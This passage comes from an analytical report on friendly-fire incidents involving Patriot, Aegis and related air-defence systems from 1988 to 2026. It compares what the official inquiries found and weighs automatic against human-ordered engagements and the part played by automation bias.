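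The battery's operating mode is also uncertain. The board's statement that the crew launched the missile suggests a human decision, as in semi-automatic mode. Its phrase "autonomous Patriot battery operation" refers to a battery working apart from its battalion headquarters, not to the firing mode. Hawley's later account implies automatic mode, since he writes that after the shootdown units put their launchers in standby so that the system could "remain" in automatic. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Both of these descriptions are general and do not establish the mode at that battery that night.

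The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. This isolation removed the crew's best outside check. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, challenged the official account in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). He inferred that the battery had not recorded its data, in which case nobody could verify that it had interrogated the Tornado properly. He also argued that the software must have classified a subsonic jet as a supersonic missile. A minute before reaching the battery, an anti-radiation missile flying at twice the speed of sound would be about 40 km away, whereas a Tornado would be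 15 to 20 km away.

On the first point, the board had evidence beyond the crew's word. It found that the battery's interrogator for encrypted IFF had worked throughout, and it found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during its mission. On speed, the board said only that the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It did not publish the speed limits.

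### The F-16, 24 March 2003

Two days later, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. A US Central Command (CENTCOM) spokesman said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy system and launched an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody.

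The pilot fired by mistake, so this was not a false engagement by Patriot. It could have become one, because the battery was preparing to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Pilots had reason to worry after the loss of the Tornado. One F-16 pilot quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* complained that Patriots regularly locked on to American jets and was glad that one radar was out of action.

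It is unclear what the crew saw or how long they had. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was in a position to stop a launch. But StrategyPage named no source, and a reporter who was with the battery recalled that everyone mistook the American missile's explosion for a mortar attack. The report that the crew had taken cover may be a garbled account of that mistake. The battery's operating mode is best treated as unknown.

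### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado loss, some Patriot units began keeping their launchers in standby while leaving the engagement software in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted another check before anything fired. This let people block a launch, but it also meant that readying a launcher could cause it to fire.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit near Karbala, in central Iraq, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By Hawley's account, the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who was in charge of the air battle there, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles,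 and the first available launcher fired. The interceptors found no ballistic missile, and Hawley believes the seeker on one of them picked up the nearby F/A-18 instead.

CENTCOM's summary of its investigation gave a different account of the track. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and reported it to the command centre. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, did the same and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. Each report made the other more convincing, but they were not independent evidence. The two radars were of the same type and ran similar software, so whatever confused one could easily confuse the other.

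It matters in practice whether the track was a mislabelled aircraft or a ghost. A working IFF exchange might correct an aircraft's label, but it cannot help with a ghost track because nothing is there to reply. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the evidence may never settle the question. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, reconstructed the incident from unnamed Army sources.

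Sources also disagree about who, or what, fired. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch. CENTCOM's summary, as quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC story), is closer to Hawley's version. It describes an order to bring the battery to "launch status", after which two missiles launched, and adds that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. Riggs's sources also described an automated launch. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, however, an operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire without checking it. On balance, the evidence favours an automatic launch that a person triggered by accident.

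Riggs writes that the crew had a highly credible missile symbol, a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on their own position and agreement from other batteries. They could have pressed one tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. The crew had only seconds, and Navy officials told White's father that less than 10 seconds passed between the launch, which White saw, and the impact.

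The tactical director could have withheld the order or aborted the missiles in flight. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair because it relied on hindsight. CENTCOM later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, which suggests senior officers did not follow the recommendation.

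Crews caught the same kind of error in other cases. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery of the same battalion saw the track of the other F/A-18 in White's flight change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display. If Riggs's sources are right, human supervision worked when a crew had time to check the data or good reason to doubt the system.

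The Army had known about false tracks before the invasion. Riggs saw a contractor's employee run into the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait shouting "Don't shoot!" as soldiers watched what turned out to be a Navy F/A-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, and an internal Army report concluded that sharing the battery's experience could have reduced the problem.

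### What the inquiries blamed

CENTCOM's finding on the Tornado was the narrowest. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators blamed a failure of the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors in the same case. The Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance throughout the war, and Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied the two shootdowns.

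| Factor | RAF board | Defense Science Board | Army Research Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | An unnoticed fault on the Tornado; the battery also lacked the codes for unencrypted IFF | Encrypted IFF performed very poorly across the force | Not a main theme |
| Communications | The battery had no direct link to its headquarters | Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share one air picture | Favoured a better-informed battalion command post |
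| Software | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad | Software and displays unsuited to skies full of friendly aircraft | Known classification errors, which nobody had fully addressed |
| Training | Taught crews to fire early and trust the system | Taught operators to trust the software | Rote drills, too little expertise, inexperienced people in key posts |
| Rules and design | Weak self-defence rules; aircraft routes that ignored Patriot positions | A largely automatic protocol | Automation without regard for what operators could realistically do |

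The RAF board and the Defense Science Board differ most on identification friend or foe (IFF). The RAF board concluded that the Tornado would not have been engaged if it had replied to the encrypted interrogation, and thought a failed power supply was the most likely reason it did not. Certain power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew could not have known to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The Defense Science Board saw a wider problem, because encrypted IFF had repeatedly performed poorly in exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

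IFF also affected classification because, according to the RAF board, Patriot identified hostile missiles partly by their lack of an IFF reply. A failed transponder therefore removed the evidence that the Tornado was friendly and also made it look more like a missile, so two apparent safeguards depended on the same device. In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) likewise found that the battery depended on a single source of identification. McCarthy looked for missing controls and unsafe interactions rather than one broken part, but worked largely from the British and American summaries, so the thesis adds more analysis than new evidence.

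The RAF board called the crew fully trained, while the US Army's own board considered crews too poorly trained for such a lethal weapon, as Hawley reported in 2007. These findings are compatible, because the crew had probably met the Army's standard and the Army's board was criticising the standard itself. The RAF board also found that training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq and on false alarms.

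The laboratory traced the causes further back than the other investigations did. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this, and operators did not learn about it in training. Everyone assumed that the crew would catch the software's errors, but no test had checked whether they could. Hawley's team called the result automation bias, but insisted that the crews had done what the Army taught them to do.

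This explanation is persuasive about why the errors were possible but explains less well why these two aircraft were lost, because the team was studying how the Army had got into that position and left the details of each incident to other investigators. Hawley describes the incidents as waiting to happen, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything. But Hawley also concedes that his field predicts the kinds of error much better than their number or timing. Much of the public evidence on the human causes comes from him, and the full reports of the Army and Defense Science Board inquiries are classified.

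The inquiries' remedies would prevent different errors. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado, at the risk of missing an unusual missile, but would not have prevented a false ballistic missile track. A better air picture could have helped in both cases. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control because software designed for heavy missile attacks had been used against nine missiles among thousands of friendly flights. More control helps only if operators have the skill and time to use it, so Hawley's team asked the Army to reconsider how much expertise the job requires.

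### What changed, and what did not

The first response came after the F/A-18 loss, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this to be practical, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was not tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

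Engineers later added a feature called Weapon Safe that, when on, requires an operator to explicitly consent to each engagement. Hawley described it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It has the same effect as keeping launchers in standby, without the drawbacks of that improvised arrangement. The Army also added more oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the system's classification and show them how to check it. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

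The US Army's manual later set different engagement rules for different types of target. According to Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The manual-mode rule protects a friendly aircraft only if Patriot has classified it as an aircraft. In 2003 the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crews who shot down the F/A-18 were responding to a ballistic missile track. Both engagements would still fall into categories that crews typically handle in automatic mode. Preventing a repeat would depend on better classification, Weapon Safe or an outside authority withholding permission.

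After 2003, the Army tested new software and a battalion fire coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, with a unit that trained until the summer of 2006. Hawley reported in 2007 that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent", though he gave no count. The new software and centre had not solved the problem for the kind of crew the Army was producing. The test could not show how well they would work with a skilled crew, because the unit had not met its training objectives. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that Patriot required more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

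In 2017 Hawley listed several problems that the Army had still not fixed:

- The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and most changes were additions to old courses.
- Operators moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.
- Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.
- Official policy required "positive human control" but had never clearly defined it. In practice, he wrote, having someone sit at the console could be enough to satisfy it.

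Hawley doubted that training could solve everything, because people are bad at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens and then intervening within seconds. But he did not oppose automatic fire. Too little trust in the machine would also be dangerous if a large salvo of ballistic missiles overwhelmed a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

### The record since 2003

Later cases are harder to attribute to Patriot. Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, on 26 August 2024, while he was helping repel a large Russian missile and drone attack. Mariana Bezuhla, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said that a Ukrainian Patriot had shot the jet down, and the air force's commander criticized her for it. Other explanations included pilot error. Her allegation is not an official finding, so the case remains a possible false engagement, and the Patriot's operating mode is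 unknown.

The loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait during the 2026 fighting between the United States and Iran is another disputed case. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences without identifying the weapon, and early press accounts disagreed over whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

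The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) makes a clearer allegation of a missed threat. It says an Iranian F-5, a 1960s fighter design, bombed Camp Buehring in Kuwait after flying in below a Patriot radar's coverage. The group campaigns for stronger missile defences and is not an official investigator, but its explanation is physically plausible. By the approximation used earlier for ship radars, an antenna 5 metres above flat ground could detect an aircraft flying at an altitude of 30 metres only within about 32 km. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft would cover that distance in about two minutes, and hills or buildings could make the warning time much shorter. If the radar never formed a track, switching Patriot to automatic mode would not have helped.

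## Investigations of shots that people ordered

It is often unclear whether a person or the software launched Patriot's missiles in 2003. There is better evidence about who made the decision to fire on two American cruisers equipped with Aegis. In July 1988, the captain of USS *Vincennes* ordered the shot that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. In December 2024, USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets, and investigators faulted the captain's decision to fire.

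People ordered these shots, although writers on autonomous weapons often cite them, especially the airliner case, as failures of autonomy. Counting them against automatic mode would make its record look worse than it is. They are still worth comparing with the automatic cases because the crews had the same kinds of radar, IFF equipment and time limits that an automatic mode would have had, and they also fired at the wrong aircraft.

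### Iran Air 655: the recording and the crew's account

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The Airbus A300 had taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, whose findings are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship had recorded its radar data and many of the buttons its operators pressed, so Fogarty could compare those records with what the crew remembered.

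| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Aboard *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | A sailor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship asks to fire at 20 miles; one officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
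| 06:53:31 | 15 | 11,400 | Altitude reports are still correct; reports of a descent soon follow |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Five seconds later, the captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The airliner climbed throughout the flight. When the ship launched its missiles, the airliner was flying at about 385 knots (710 km/h) inside a 20-mile-wide civilian airway, a little over 3 miles from the centreline. The ship's crew believed that an Iranian F-14 was descending and accelerating towards them.

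The F-14 label began with an IFF reply that probably came from another aircraft. The sailor who supervised identification selected the airliner as it left the runway and interrogated it. The IFF device accepted replies only from a limited area, which an operator had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. The sailor left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry its signal to the ship. The reply was in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, although the only code that the ship's main computer attached to the airliner was in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use.

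The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the tactical information coordinator, who made them, had a console that displayed the correct altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit an expected event. Fogarty also considered whether the coordinator had simply read out the distance, which was falling, and others had heard it as altitude. Three other people supported the coordinator's account, but they may not have reached it independently. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

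The recording also contains a possible source for the reports of high speed. *Vincennes* first called the airliner track 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match another ship's number. A British destroyer later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. At 06:52 an operator selected 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two people aboard *Vincennes* remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, though the match may be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that finding does not cover the reuse of 4474.

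The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away and without Aegis, was tracking the same aircraft. Some of its sailors thought the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and one officer judged that it was no threat. Their task was easier because *Sides* was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading toward the ship. Even so, their judgement is evidence that a crew could look at the data available that morning and not conclude that the aircraft was a fighter.

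### Who authorised the shot

Captain Will Rogers III, who commanded *Vincennes*, decided to fire. His crew told the regional commander that they intended to fire at what they believed was an F-14 when it was 20 miles away, and the commander agreed on condition that they warn the aircraft first. They broadcast warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies and got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to the civilian frequency because they were busy with the climb and with air traffic control. Rogers chose to wait when the aircraft reached 20 miles, and turned the firing key when it was between 11 and 12 miles away.

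Aegis fired only after the ship's air warfare coordinator completed a sequence of actions at a console. Several times in the last minute or so, this officer pressed "assign" or "engage", but the console only displayed a prompt to select a weapon. Before launch, another operator asked for a verbal order to engage and received it. These steps fit the definition of "semi-automatic mode", though the inquiry did not use that term. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in an automatic mode but took no part because "hold fire" was switched on.

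Several people stood between the radar and Rogers's decision to fire, but they did not check the information independently. For the Gulf deployment, Rogers had put his most trusted air warfare officer beside him as an adviser and left the regular coordinator's post to an officer who had not completed the formal qualification. The adviser also spoke for the ship on the radio link to headquarters. According to General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, the adviser could have seen on his console that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed on the coordinator's reports without checking them. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats.

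Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct altitude would have settled the question. He noted that an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still flying straight at the ship without answering, and that an attacker could have used a civilian code. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The sequence of events supports Crist's view, because Rogers had already held fire once on the evidence Crowe listed, and after that the aircraft got closer and the reports of a descent came in.

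Fogarty blamed neither the equipment nor culpable conduct by the crew, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into an area of combat. An administrative censure followed Crist's review, but the U.S. Department of Defense directed Crist in a memorandum to withdraw it.

The crew were also afraid of failing to fire at a real threat. After USS *Stark* failed to stop two missiles fourteen months earlier, Washington had revised the rules of engagement to make clear that captains need not wait for someone to shoot first. Fogarty listed the memory of *Stark* among the reasons for Rogers's decision. The new rules reduced the risk of missing another threat, but they also let captains fire on less evidence.

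### The displays

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. Crowe added that nobody had promised it could identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The ship's computers held the aircraft's correct altitude and speed, and Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on that data alone, he might not have fired.

That information was hard to get to Rogers. Four large screens in front of the decision makers in the ship's combat information centre, the room where the crew fight the ship, showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show altitude. The correct altitude was a number on smaller console readouts, which people had to look for, and they had to compare several readings to know whether the aircraft was climbing. Operators could add labels to the large screens, and at 06:50 one of them wrongly labelled the airliner "F-14".

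Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a study of how to make the IFF device follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted a label such as "ascending" or "descending" and a way to separate crucial data from the rest. He had visited an Aegis training site with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and admitted that their eyes were inexperienced. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The proposals were reasonable inferences from one accident rather than results from trials, so the inquiry cannot show how often a better display would change a captain's decision.

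### Would automatic fire have spared the airliner?

A narrow automatic mode probably would not have fired on the airliner that the crew of *Vincennes* shot down. Crews reportedly reserve full automatic fire for anti-ship cruise missiles, and an airliner climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots does not look much like one. One of the computer rules active aboard *Vincennes* labelled unknown aircraft as enemies only if they were flying between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. Censors removed parts of the other rules from the public version of the investigation report, so the full criteria are unknown.

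The regional command's directive required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction after the shootdown. If engineers had programmed Aegis with a broader rule of engaging any such aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings, it might have fired on the airliner at 20 miles, more than a minute before Rogers did, even though its radar data was accurate.

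Matching flights to a timetable would not have been a reliable safeguard either. The sailor who supervised identification checked the airline schedules, but the aircraft took off 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes passed from detection to impact, so the case gives little support to the argument that only a machine would have been fast enough. Automation could have shown the crew that the aircraft was climbing and left the decision with Rogers.

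### Two later airliners

People also fired the missiles that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176. A Dutch court found in 2022 that a Buk, a Soviet-designed mobile missile system, had brought down the Malaysian aircraft. The court thought the crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft. Nobody has publicly identified that crew, so there is no account of what their displays showed.

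Iran's investigators reported that before Flight 752 was shot down, soldiers had moved a Tor, a Russian short-range missile system, without realigning it properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The operator mistook the departing airliner for an incoming missile, could not reach headquarters, and fired without the required permission. This account comes from the state whose forces were responsible, and other governments criticised it as incomplete. If it is accurate, the approval procedure was sound as written but failed when the operator could not contact headquarters.

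### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, *Gettysburg* was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. American aircraft had just struck targets of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports, citing a US official, that the carrier's strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

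*Gettysburg* also fired two SM-2 missiles at F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile reached them, and rescuers recovered both. The second crew accelerated and watched the other missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' report on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

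The jets had appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of how this happened. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. Sometimes it showed old replies, and sometimes it failed to match replies to the tracks on a network that combines data from several ships. Link 16, which aircraft and ships use to share their positions, had also been unreliable for weeks. It was down for about three hours that evening, but was working again more than two hours before the shots.

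Several other sources of information were also weak. *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before firing, and the radar on the strike group's airborne warning aircraft had problems. The ship was also changing watches, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). People aboard believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

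The new watch did not know that IFF was faulty, so they took the lack of a reply as information about the aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that a working IFF system fails to get a reply from one friendly jet in 50. A missile never replies, so silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the system is down, it gets no reply from either, and silence is not evidence of which one it is. Much the same happened with the Tornado in 2003, except that the fault was then probably in the aircraft.

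The investigators also found that *Gettysburg*'s crew and the rest of the strike group were barely familiar with how each other operated. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it about three days earlier. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. *Gettysburg* was responsible for the group's air defence, yet it took no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand how the jets would return. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the last meaning that subordinates did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16.

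The battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, Air Force Times reported. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," and other calls to cease fire went unheard or unheeded. The two missiles were launched about a minute apart, so more could have been launched during the delay. The ability to stop a weapon gives little protection when the people who recognise the mistake cannot reach its operators.

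### The captain's decision and the missing mode

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025, and in Task & Purpose). The captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not restore his understanding of it. The investigators also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. According to Breaking Defense, they criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy had relieved Captain Justin Hodges of command in January 2025. It has not said what other penalties it imposed.

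None of this establishes the Aegis mode, which does not appear in the Navy's summary or the detailed press accounts of the investigation. The Navy heavily redacted the report it released. The finding against the captain's decision strongly suggests that a person ordered the shots, as in semi-automatic mode, and would be harder to explain if Aegis had selected and fired at the jets without approval. The case therefore belongs with human-ordered shots, with the mode recorded as inferred.

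The equipment fault affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem in how Aegis worked with IFF was "across the board". The officer also said that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting, and that the Navy had identified several faults in Aegis software during it that posed some risk to crews. TWZ reported that by December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, a sum that covers more than the IFF fault that misled the crew of *Gettysburg*. Other crews had apparently worked with the same fault without shooting down a friendly jet, which suggests that it was dangerous mainly in combination with poor planning, distraction and a real attack.

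Automatic mode would probably not have prevented this shootdown and might have made it worse. It would have received the same unmatched IFF replies and "unknown" tracks. Because its programmed criteria are secret, it is unclear whether they would have excluded a jet slowing down to land, which may fly higher and slower than a cruise missile. If they had allowed the system to fire at the first two jets, they might also have allowed it to fire at the third, at which the crew did not fire. A fully automatic engagement would also have left less time for anyone to notice that the jets were in line to land.

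Another kind of automation, software that compared IFF replies with known friendly aircraft, could have warned the new watch that the system had stopped working properly. It would have addressed the crew's false belief directly without changing who fired.

### Person or machine

The two captains made similar mistakes, but their investigators reached opposite conclusions, partly because the investigators applied different tests. Fogarty asked whether Rogers acted prudently on the information "available to and used by" him, which included false reports from trusted subordinates. The *Gettysburg* investigators measured the decision against the "totality of information available". Rogers might also have been faulted under the second test, because the consoles around him showed the aircraft climbing. A verdict on a captain is therefore a poor guide to how much of an error came from the person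 and how much from the equipment.

The press has treated the question as a choice between blaming people and blaming machines. Before Fogarty's findings came out, Navy leaders feared that the airliner disaster would discredit Aegis, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the leaked findings as a verdict against its operators. The headline is fair about the radar data, which were correct, but less fair about the rest of the equipment. No component broke, but the design made the mistake easier because the IFF device needed manual adjustment and the large screens did not show altitude.

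Accounts of *Gettysburg* contain a similar confusion. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed, yet described an IFF malfunction in the same article. Perhaps "mechanical" meant broken hardware, but the crew still decided using equipment that did not work properly. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the responsibility, admitting that he had not properly assessed the combined risk from the strike group's equipment and its lack of practice.

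A record is more useful if it separates who made the final decision from where the false belief came from. People made the final decision in both cases. The false belief about Flight 655 came mainly from people who misread or misreported accurate data, though an awkward IFF device contributed. Aboard *Gettysburg*, it came from faulty equipment and from people who did not know about the fault. Both cases weaken the assumption that a human order is a reliable safeguard, because a person who depends on what the machine displays can approve its errors or add new ones. They do not show that automatic mode fires at friendly aircraft.

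The first official account may also repeat the crew's mistake. Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles per hour and outside its usual airway. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted each point. Much of the false account matches the ship's report after the shooting, which described an aircraft descending at 445 knots, or about 512 miles per hour. Investigators used recorded data to correct the account within weeks. Investigators of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown reportedly had no such recording.

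### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Sometimes the first account of an incident doesn't make clear which weapon was used. On the morning of 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences the same day. Many readers would have taken this to mean a ground-based missile system such as Patriot, which Kuwait operates.

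Within days, reporters had a different explanation. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that a single F/A-18 had launched three missiles and destroyed all three jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed that report, but TWZ could not confirm it independently. The *Journal*'s three sources were describing initial reports, so they may have agreed because they relied on the same early information.

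CENTCOM's wording is compatible with either explanation, since fighters can be part of a country's air defences. Adding the three F-15Es to Patriot's two shootdowns of 2003 would raise the number to five, but CENTCOM's phrase did not name Patriot. If a fighter pilot fired, the case is not evidence about supervised autonomous defensive systems, although it shows that a person close to the target can also misidentify it.

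Investigators appear to have published no final finding. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that a September 2026 tally by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire. That term does not identify the weapon or the person who fired it. In December, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) still called the losses "apparent" friendly fire and counted four jets in all. A few days earlier, an F-16 had crashed after what *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (Scripps News, 2026) described as a targeting error by another US aircraft. On present evidence, a Kuwaiti pilot is more likely than Patriot to have shot down the F-15Es, and their losses should stay out of Patriot's record unless investigators find otherwise.

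## Case reports on ship guns, rocket interceptors and vehicle protection

Short-range systems have the least time to act and therefore the strongest reason to fire automatically, but researchers have studied their errors less than those of Patriot and Aegis. The four case studies in Bode and Watts cover the three airliners and Patriot's friendly-fire incidents, not ship guns, Iron Dome or vehicle protection systems. The evidence on those weapons comes from naval inquiries, ministers' statements and press reports, and its quality varies a lot.

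An official inquiry is the strongest evidence available, even where the public has seen only a summary. A statement that a navy or ministry makes soon after an accident is weaker, because investigators sometimes overturn it. Press reports that rely on unnamed officials are weaker still. Several of the cases involve stray fire, meaning rounds that hit something other than what the weapon was aimed at, and are not false engagements in the strict sense.

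Official accident lists can be incomplete. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II* is meant to cover accidents that caused a death or the loss of a ship, except for single sailors lost overboard and many accidents on aircraft carriers. It includes several accidents that killed one person, and a steam leak that killed ten people aboard USS *Iwo Jima* in 1990. But it omits the 1989 accident in which another ship's Phalanx killed an officer aboard *Iwo Jima*.

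### Phalanx fire that hit friendly ships

That officer was Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the navigator of *Iwo Jima*, an amphibious assault ship. On 11 October 1989 (some later accounts give the 10th), *Iwo Jima* and the amphibious cargo ship USS *El Paso* were taking part in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Objects fired from *El Paso*'s Phalanx struck Kirtley and another sailor; the other sailor survived. In its first statement, the Navy did not identify the objects or explain why they had hit the wrong ship.

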